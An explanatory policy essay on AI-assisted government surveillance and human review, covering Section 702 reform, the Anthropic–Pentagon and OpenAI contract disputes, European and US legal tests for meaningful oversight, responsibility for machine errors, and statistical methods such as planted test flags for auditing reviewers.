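A bill in Congress, the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, would make clear that automated searches of the Section 702 store are queries too. It would define a query as using one or more terms, manually or automatically, to retrieve information from all or part of the store, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). That definition would cover the FBI's participants filter, and staff would have to document every query.

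Under the bill, officials would need a court order or a warrant to read the results of a search for an American, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and defence against cyberattacks. ARI points out that officials could still check without a warrant whether a person appears in the store, which partly answers the complaint that the bill would slow investigations.

These rules suit a search for a name better than they suit an open-ended instruction. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to find everyone whose stored messages sound angry about an air strike. She has not named an American, so the warrant rule would apply only if finding information about Americans was a significant purpose of her search. Her instruction might also count as only one query in the yearly total, even if the model read a million messages to carry it out.

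The bill's warrant requirement would still depend on a person looking, because the bill restricts what federal officers and employees may access. If the model read an American's emails and gave the analyst only its conclusion, a court might have to decide whether she had accessed the contents.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

When software replaces analysts, its supplier gains some of the analysts' power to refuse. Anthropic used that power in February 2026, when its model was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

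Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for firms with ties to China, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its restrictions. Amodei refused the day before the deadline.

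According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. Amodei answered that some of it is legal because the law has not kept up with AI. For example, he said, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for very large numbers of people.

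A promise to obey the law is enough if "mass surveillance" means only what the law already forbids, but it leaves a large gap if the term includes analysing purchased data. The Brennan Center reports that Anthropic particularly wanted to stop the military from using Claude to analyse location records, financial information and other data it had bought. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon offered new wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson said it came with legal language that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

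Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also argued that the government, rather than a private company, should have the final say over how the military uses the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. This is a serious objection, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, but he would not remove the two exceptions.

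### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the deadline, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement to provide the Pentagon with AI for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which allows the AI to be used for "all lawful purposes". The original version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints.

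After criticism, the two sides agreed on stronger wording, which OpenAI published on 2 March. Under it, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also states that it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. As written, this covers Amodei's main example. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The two sides had not formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it the next day.

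The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap. Legal experts told Metz that the Pentagon could still analyse information about Americans that it picked up while watching foreigners, including emails like those from the cousin in Ohio. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, added that OpenAI might not notice a violation and could at most cancel the service and sue for damages.

OpenAI replies that it does not rely on the contract alone, and that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand now, so the government could not loosen its terms by changing the law. The company says it also runs the models on its own cloud system, uses software to check for forbidden uses, and will have security-cleared staff "in the loop". These staff would add human review of what the Pentagon does with the software. Their value would depend on how many uses each of them has to check, how much they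 can see and whether they can stop a use, but OpenAI's statement does not give these details.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought the new wording dealt with the questions the first version had left open about legal surveillance with AI. But he said the public should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

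### The dispute in court

Hegseth carried out his threat, and in March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that what matters legally is what a company does, not why. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The Pentagon can therefore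 keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it.

This could make it risky for any supplier to refuse. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the court in October that the government could now punish any company that falls out of favour. They warned that AI companies might stop building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

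Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Both lawsuits are about the supply chain label, so neither is likely to settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse the data it buys about Americans.

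## What the law accepts as human review, and who answers for mistakes

OpenAI says its staff will be "in the loop" when the Pentagon uses its models, but it has not explained what they must do. Courts and governments have had to be more specific, because a flagged person's rights can depend on whether a human reviewed the flag. To decide what counts as review, some ask only who made the final decision, while others ask what the reviewer checked or how much they relied on the software.

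### When software is "a principal basis"

In the United States, most federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum's safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such AI before using it, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, monitor it and train the people who act on its output. Where appropriate, people affected by the AI must also be able to get a timely human review and appeal.

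OMB presumes that many police uses of AI, including face recognition and vehicle tracking, are high-impact. But an agency can decide that its own tool is not if an official explains why in writing. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive safeguards, and small, short pilots are exempt. OMB's memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not apply the safeguards, so it does little to protect people whose messages intelligence analysts search.

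The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and the border agency CBP, has often decided that its own tools are not high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, mostly because the software only supported a decision. The 46 included ELITE, the app that shows ICE officers where to find people they might deport. The department argued that ELITE's outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and were not a principal basis for any decision that significantly affects someone, although an address is what an officer most needs when choosing which home to visit.

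A high-impact label does not guarantee the safeguards either. The department labeled Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, high-impact, but eight months after officers began using it, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the tool.

The department updated its inventory in July and filled in most of the missing entries, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But it also moved ICE's number-plate tool, which had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, credited the department for revisiting the list but called the changes "puzzling and uneven".

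### The surveillance tower

The department's treatment of its border towers shows how it uses human review in these decisions. A tower's software scans the camera's view for people, vehicles and animals. If it classifies something as probably a person, it alerts border agents, who decide whether to send a patrol.

The department's December 2024 inventory, published under an earlier memorandum with a similar test, classed a system of this kind as not affecting rights. The department did so because an agent reviews the output before making a decision, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Froude quotes the department's more recent explanation that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

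That argument has some merit. An alert is neither an identification nor a criminal accusation, and a simple ground sensor that detects footsteps can also trigger a patrol. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026) explains that the department distinguishes between tools that detect movement and tools that identify or track people. Civil-liberties groups such as EFF reply that the towers take high-resolution pictures, which the government could analyse later.

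Froude objects to what the towers already do. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed agents go, and she considers even an encounter with those agents a significant effect on a migrant's rights. Just Security adds that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one.

Suppose a tower sends 200 alerts in a night. An agent looks at the pictures, dismisses 150 as cattle or ranch workers, and sends patrols to check the other 50. Her judgment was a principal basis for those patrols, but so were the alerts, because no patrol would have gone without them. If a patrol then questions a man and arrests him because he has no right to be in the country, the arrest depends mainly on what the officers learned from him. The department therefore has a stronger case about arrests than about patrols.

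OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the presence of a reviewer doesn't settle how a system is classified. A footnote allows an agency to exempt software whose output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. To apply this exemption properly, the agency has to examine how much the output influences the decision, as well as whether a person sees it.

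The department uses the existence of human review as a reason not to require training, testing or monitoring, all of which could make that review better. M-25-21 does not require anyone to check whether the agent who dismisses 150 alerts is judging them well or dismissing alerts that show lost hikers.

Her job could also get harder. According to a government audit cited by EFF, the department plans to expand from 830 towers to 2,300 by 2034. If alerts per tower and the number of reviewers stay the same, an agent who has 30 seconds per alert today would have about 11. CBP said in 2022 that it expected autonomous systems to reduce the number of people needed to monitor them, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026).

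CBP can reasonably want fewer people monitoring empty desert. After Texas put its border cameras online in 2006 and invited the public to watch, visits to the website steadily fell. But auditors have repeatedly found that the department's staffing has not kept up with its sensors, so it should at least show that it has enough people to review the alerts.

### What European judges expect

The German staff who reject 59 per cent of their cases work under an EU directive on airline passengers' data. According to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, the directive requires a person to review every match individually "by non-automated means". A Belgian human rights group challenged the directive before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU upheld it in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) but interpreted it much more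 strictly. The campaign group EDRi regretted that the directive survived in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022).

The judges were troubled by official figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five out of six people flagged were found on review to be wrong matches. They held that each country must give its reviewers clear and objective criteria. A reviewer must check whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software discriminates. She must not pass the match on if she finds no grounds for reasonable suspicion, and her conclusion takes priority over the software's.

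As *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains, the judges also ruled that the software may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have issued an alert about. Officials must set its criteria in advance, which rules out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. A reviewer can hardly explain a match, or defend it in court, if nobody knows why the software made it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that learns its criteria once and then stays fixed.

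The judgment sets no minimum time for a review, and the published German figures do not show how well staff meet its requirements when they review pattern matches.

In a judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the CJEU considered what happens when someone relies too heavily on a score. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision.

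The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the German court's view, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lack legal protection, because the lender could say that a human had decided and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

The reasoning fits any reviewer who usually follows a score, but the judgment does not directly bind the police. A separate EU directive covers them, and it also restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Judges may well interpret "solely" the same way there.

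In 2017, British police in Durham introduced software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers chose between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS, they frequently followed the software's recommendation. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the software's ratings could count as decisions even though officers had the final say.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used by police and border agencies, to design them so that reviewers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. If software identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

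A second reviewer could help a great deal, but only if she works independently. In the earlier example of ten million people, one reviewer accepted 3,000 of the 10,000 wrong matches, or 30 per cent. If a second reviewer independently accepted 30 per cent of those 3,000, both would wrongly confirm only 900 people. If she saw the first reviewer's answers and went along with 80 per cent of the wrong ones, both would wrongly confirm 2,400.

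The Act allows an exception for police, migration, border control and asylum if the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A private company might then need two reviewers where the police need only one. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

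Suppose the railway police's reviewer confirms a flag after ten seconds because the score is 93. If each of these rules applied to her, they would lead to quite different results:

| Rule | What matters | Result of the ten-second review |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 as the department applies it | Whether the software only supports a human decision | The safeguards do not apply |
| M-25-21 as Just Security reads it | Whether the score was an important factor | The safeguards apply |
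| Passenger-data judgment | Whether she checked the match against objective criteria | The review fails |
| SCHUFA judgment | Whether she drew strongly on the score | The score counts as the decision |
| Article 14 | Whether the system lets her understand and override it | The system may pass, since the article sets no minimum time |

### Whether anyone has opened the file

American courts have also had to decide whether software can replace a person looking at a file. Email companies scan attachments for images of child sexual abuse. Their software turns each file into a short code that identifies it, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as illegal. The company reports any match to a national clearing house, which passes it to the police.

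Police normally need a warrant to open someone's private files, but not to repeat a search that a private company has already made, as long as they go no further than the company did. This rule is harder to apply when the company's software has matched a file but no employee has opened it.

In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed a detective to open such files without a warrant because the hash match made their contents virtually certain. Another appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four attachments to images that an employee had seen before, but nobody at Google had opened Wilson's copies. The court held that the government needed a warrant because it learned more than Google had by viewing the files. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), a third court largely agreed with *Wilson* but let prosecutors use the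 evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

Under the Wilson ruling, police need a warrant to look at a file that only software has examined. If an employee has already opened the file, police may look at it without a warrant, so human review can leave the user worse off. But the employee may also see that the software is wrong and not report the file.

The argument in Miller depends on the reliability of hashes, so it is weaker for AI that judges pictures nobody has seen before. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Google's AI had flagged photographs a San Francisco father took of his toddler for a doctor. Google normally had an employee confirm such a flag before reporting it, but an employee could not tell from the photographs why the father had taken them. Police obtained a warrant, searched his account and cleared him.

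### When nobody seems responsible

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for certain machine errors. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that we can blame people for what a machine does only if they could control it or predict its behaviour. If a machine keeps learning after the sale, its maker and its user may both be unable to control it or predict what it will do.

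In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He thinks it would be unfair to blame a programmer who had warned the army about the weapon's limits, or a commander who could not control its choice of target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He believes a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concludes armies should not use such weapons.

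One reply is that people can often predict how many mistakes a system will make, even if they can't predict which ones. An officer who adopted Lavender's list after the army's test could expect it to contain thousands of errors. He can be held responsible for deciding that this many were acceptable, though he may not be to blame for missing a particular one.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human review puts the blame on the wrong person, even though it seems to close the responsibility gap by having a person approve each decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she studied accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where many people and machines shared control but the blame fell mainly on the operators closest to the failure. Green has the same worry about laws that require human oversight.

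Elish's theory fits what happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the system. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

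In surveillance and war, junior reviewers have often escaped blame. The city of Detroit, rather than a police officer, paid Robert Williams for his wrongful arrest. Porcha Woodruff lost her case against the officer who had her arrested. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. UN investigators attributed the Minab school strike to the United States, but no American official has publicly taken responsibility.

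People knew who had sought Woodruff's arrest, and the Pentagon could find out who had approved the Kabul strike. Those people went unpunished because of their superiors' decisions and legal standards that protect officers. Unpredictable software did not cause these outcomes, although they resemble Matthias's gap. A legislature or an army can change the rules that protected these people without being able to predict what a learning machine will do.

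Robodebt supports the same conclusion. The Australian government had removed the officers who used to check each case, which left hardly any junior staff to blame. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. This shows that investigators can trace responsibility to senior officials when no reviewer was involved. But the findings came seven years after the first complaints, and Robodebt followed a simple rule that anyone could have understood. Tracing responsibility would be harder with software whose errors nobody could have foreseen.

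### When it is fair to blame a reviewer

It is fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error only if she had enough information, time, skill and authority, much as Crootof and colleagues suggest. Washington State's face recognition law requires agencies to subject high-impact decisions to "meaningful human review", which it defines as review by trained people who have the authority to change the decision. This definition covers skill and authority but not information or time, so a trained officer with that authority could meet it by looking at a blurred photograph for five seconds.

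If the Minab reviewers had only old satellite pictures, most of the blame belongs to whoever failed to update the database or supply newer pictures. An Israeli officer who followed orders to spend 20 seconds on each target had too little time to discover that a phone had passed to someone else. Passport officers who pick the wrong face may be doing their best, and a manager who knows how often they fail should not rely on them alone.

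People can also check a system without having the authority to change it. The EDPS describes how England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Advisers in that position can be blamed for staying silent, but not for failing to stop the regulator.

These conditions do not excuse a reviewer who ignores what she already knows. The detectives in Christopher Gatlin's case had months to investigate and knew that the victim had first chosen another man. The software gave them the wrong name, but they were responsible for how they obtained the identification. An analyst who looks up a former girlfriend has even less excuse, and the FBI now treats such searches as intentional misconduct.

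Clear rules also make it easier to blame the right person. Detroit officers once had some reason to think that a face match and a lineup were enough for an arrest. Since the city's settlement with Williams, an officer who relies on those alone breaks a written rule, and so does a supervisor who knowingly approves the warrant request.

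## How to test a review step and make it work

An inspector, a court or the agency itself can find out how often reviewers are right by checking their workload, planting test flags, looking for missed cases and following what happens after they reject a flag. A rule that a trained person must confirm every flag does not provide this information.

### Fit the flags to the staff

Suppose the railway police can spare only eight reviewers, and each has six hours a day left to review flags after meetings and breaks. At 20 minutes a flag, each can review three an hour, so together they can review 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 flags a day.

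With the threshold at 90, the software sends 600 flags a day, of which 12 are correct. Eight reviewers would have less than five minutes for each flag, and the force would need 34 reviewers to spend 20 minutes on each. If it can't hire 26 more, it has to raise the threshold until the software sends about 137 flags a day, which leaves the eight reviewers time for seven test flags.

If 8 of the 137 are correct, the force is letting four gun couriers a day go so that reviewers can examine the other flags properly. It should put that estimate in writing next to the cost of 26 more reviewers, because a police chief or minister ought to make this choice, not the engineer who sets the threshold. The force also needs a rule for busy days. If 200 flags arrive on a Friday, the extra ones can wait or lapse, but reviewers shouldn't speed up and officers shouldn't act on flags that nobody has read.

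### Plant wrong flags and count the confirmations

Next, someone outside the review team mixes in flags he knows are wrong and counts how many the reviewers confirm. He should add some correct ones too, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The wrong flags used to test reviewers have to resemble the software's real mistakes, such as flagging a phone that has a new owner or a man who shares a suspect's name. A tester can build them from old flags that later evidence disproved, changing the names and dates. If a reviewer confirms one, the tester has to catch it before officers go to someone's door.

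A crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, has done something similar since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents cases and submits them through the police property room. Staff take names from a fake-name website and addresses from online maps. They buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the seller's label and pack the vials in an ordinary police kit. For fingerprint tests, staff volunteers leave prints that the local database lists under false names. The laboratory presents these cases as burglaries or similar crimes because examiners search prints from such crimes only in the local database, which keeps the fakes out of the state and federal ones.

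By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases and recognised only 51 as tests. A busy laboratory can therefore hide tests from its own experts, but these figures don't show whether the tests made the experts more accurate.

Hiding the tests matters because people may take more care when they know someone is checking. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on hidden samples than on declared ones. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended hidden tests in 2009 as a more precise measure of a worker's accuracy. If an agency reports its reviewers' results from an announced exam, those results probably reflect their best work.

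### What a clean result proves

Reviewers who confirm none of 300 planted wrong flags may still occasionally confirm a wrong flag. If they wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of such flags, the chance that they would confirm none of the 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians would say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

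When no test has failed, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. If p is the true rate and n the number of tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases.

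| Planted wrong flags, none confirmed | True rate is probably below | Time needed at seven a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 9 days |
| 300 | 1% | 6 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 14 months |

A rate of 1 per cent is good, but the railway police's reviewers see 129 wrong flags a day, so they would still wrongly confirm more than one innocent traveller a day, or about 470 a year. If they confirmed six of the 300 tests, the best estimate would be 2 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent.

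The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Tests on the same eight people are not fully independent, because one reviewer may be much worse than the others. Each reviewer gets about 38 of the 300 tests, and passing all 38 shows only that her own failure rate is probably below 8 per cent. Judging individual reviewers therefore takes many more tests than judging the team.

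### When reviewers recognise the tests

Airports have long used software to test what their security officers miss. It adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, and the officer learns afterwards whether she spotted the threat. At many airports, an officer who misses too many of these pictures must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these pictures. The officers judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for pictures of loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for pictures of bags.

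Staff at the airport detected 88 per cent of the planted threat pictures. If they spotted some because the pictures looked fake, the detection rate for real weapons could be lower. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that staff might start looking for flaws in the pictures instead of for weapons. They still think the method serves its purpose, because two thirds of the pictures looked realistic.

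Automatic insertion takes less work, but the tests are easier to spot than Houston's, which reviewers seldom recognize. A surveillance agency could ask reviewers to report any flag they suspect is a test, then exclude the tests they identified correctly from its results. Reviewers who know that some flags are tests, but can't tell which, have a reason to check every flag carefully.

Planted flags can also give reviewers the feedback they otherwise lack. Passport staff seldom learn which faces they got wrong, which may be why experience helped them so little. Reviewers could discuss their errors in a monthly session, since immediate feedback would reveal each test. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS's paper on human oversight, recommends training reviewers on cases where the software failed and cites research in which this reduced automation bias.

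### Look for the cases that reviewers and software missed

The inspector should then draw a random sample of rejected flags and investigate them more thoroughly than the reviewers could. Suppose reviewers reject 3,600 flags in a month, and the inspector samples 200 and finds that two were correct. That suggests 36 mistaken rejections that month, but the sample is small, so the true number could be from about four to 130.

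Random sampling is a poor way to estimate how many real cases the software failed to flag. In the example of ten million people, 100 of whom are real cases, an inspector might examine 10,000 unflagged people and find no real cases. By the rule of three, the share of missed cases is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would allow for up to 3,000 missed cases among ten million people. Since there are only 100 real cases in total, the inspector has intruded on the privacy of 10,000 people and learned almost nothing about how many cases the software missed.

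A better method starts with couriers whom police caught without the software. If police arrested 20 after tip-offs and the software had flagged 12 of them, it may be missing about 40 per cent of couriers. The estimate is rough because 20 is a small number and couriers who attract tip-offs may be unusual, but nobody has to search through innocent people's messages to make it.

Some agencies may want to review only a sample of the software's decisions. The EDPS accepts that this can be practical when there are a large number of decisions, but notes that harm may occur before anyone reviews them. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

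### Follow the clock and the rejected flag

The audit log records how long each reviewer had a flag open. Average times can mislead, because a reviewer can safely reject an obvious misreading in 30 seconds but needs longer to establish that a man is smuggling guns. The inspector should therefore look at confirmations separately. The inspector should also check which records the reviewer opened, because a flag can stay open while the reviewer is away from her desk.

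To find out whether rejecting a flag prevents further action, the inspector can follow 50 rejected flags through every system that received them and check whether an officer stopped the traveller anyway, another agency kept a copy, or the software flagged him again the next morning. A drill with a planted alert might have shown the school in Baltimore County that its principal could still act on an alert that safety staff had cancelled.

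### Design choices and the evidence for them

Some of the best evidence from real surveillance supports requiring approval from outside the unit. Improper queries in the FBI's batch jobs almost disappeared once a lawyer had to approve every batch. Outside approval takes time, and a lawyer from the same department may share its priorities. In an emergency, an agency can let reviewers act first and seek approval within a day, as long as it publishes how often they do so. If a third of all cases are treated as emergencies, the exception defeats the purpose of requiring approval.

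Written reasons give an auditor something to check and may make reviewers stop and think. They can also become stock phrases that reviewers paste into every form. If only rejections need a reason, reviewers may reject too rarely, as the emissions experiment suggested. Green lists written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the software's answer has helped in some experiments, but it takes longer, and the railway reviewer would still know that the software suspects the traveller. She could, however, read a random selection of his messages and record an opinion before she sees the four that the software picked. The log would then record how often the software's selection changed her mind, which directly measures its influence. The EDPS suggests recording a first judgment this way to detect automation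 bias, if the work isn't urgent.

A second reviewer can check the first one's decision or judge the same flag without knowing that decision. The EDPS says checking suits decisions that allow time for reflection, while judging separately reduces the influence of the first person's opinion. In Houston's firearms section, the second examiner can normally see the first one's notes and conclusions, but managers hide them in some cases. Hundl and colleagues describe this procedure without reporting whether it reduces errors, and there seems to be no published field trial of it in surveillance. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches, but allows exceptions for the police.

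If two people reviewed every flag, the railway police could examine only 72 a day. It would take less time to give a second reviewer only the flags that the first one confirmed, perhaps 20 a day, mixed with 20 rejected ones so that she can't guess the first decision. Those 40 flags would take a little over two reviewers' time. But two people can be misled by the same look-alike, so a second review helps most when the second reviewer consults different records.

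A right to refuse does little good if managers can punish reviewers for using it. Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and advisers were formally allowed to change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade changes. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

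No published study seems to have tested whether legal protection for reviewers leads them to reject more wrong flags. An inspector could at least compare the appraisals and promotions of reviewers who reject often with those of their colleagues. Legal protection may also shield reviewers who reject flags out of prejudice or laziness. An agency can address this by sending a disputed flag to someone else, who decides without knowing who rejected it.

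Published override rates let outsiders notice when reviewers reject nothing. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. How worrying that is depends on how often the software is wrong. Setting a target for the override rate would be worse than publishing it, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting flags at random. Agencies should instead publish the results for planted flags, counting wrong and correct flags separately. There is no good evidence yet that publication by itself makes reviewers more accurate.

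### Who checks the reviewers

Outside auditors can ask questions that a reviewer has no time or authority to ask. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. The reviewer handles single results as they arrive, developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce the rules. Developers are therefore better placed than the reviewer to notice bias against one district. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, but acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand when it works.

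Outside oversight of bulk surveillance is also a legal requirement in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights expects effective safeguards against abuse, but in *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues point out that case law gives little detail on what an oversight body should look like. They examine its independence, access to information and technical expertise, and treat approving surveillance and supervising it afterwards as separate functions. A judge who approves an operation may be reluctant to find later that it was a mistake.

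The EDPS wants regular external audits and passes on six principles from the researcher Johann Laux, who assumes that reviewers and their employers may fail. Among other things, he would limit how long auditors stay in post, let affected people go to court and make organisations publish tests of their human oversight. The EDPS adds that this may not work if an organisation's own norms are biased.

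Audits have exposed abuses, including the FBI's searches for 19,000 political donors. But auditors who only read the log would have missed the FBI filter that left no record. They need to use the system themselves, try every available route to a person's messages and check which attempts the log records.

### Proof before the software goes live

All these tests can take place after an agency has bought the software, when it has reasons to defend the purchase. Green would instead assume that human review doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why the decision is suitable for software, since some uses may be unacceptable however accurate the software is. It would also have to show that the software is reliable and that people can oversee it.

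He proposes testing how well people and the software work together, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use it. The agency should go ahead only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that staff can do the checking expected of them. It would then keep monitoring the staff, because people's use of software can change over time. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology, although that rule does not by itself require testing the reviewers.

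Testing is less expensive than it may seem. Three hundred tests at 20 minutes each take 100 hours, or about two days' work for each of the eight railway reviewers. Building realistic tests takes longer, perhaps an hour each, but the expense is small compared with that of a system that watches every passenger. A small police force could share its tests with others that use the same software.

An army at war can't wait months for a committee to hold a public hearing, but urgency is a weaker reason to skip the test. Two weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found time to check several hundred of Lavender's flags by hand. They could have mixed some of the incorrect flags into their officers' work and counted how many the officers approved in their 20-second reviews.

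Secrecy is a harder problem, because criminals can exploit knowing the threshold or the share of couriers the software misses. An agency could give the full results to a court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance and publish only how often reviewers confirm wrong flags. The public would then have to trust that court or committee, which is one reason it needs its own technical staff.

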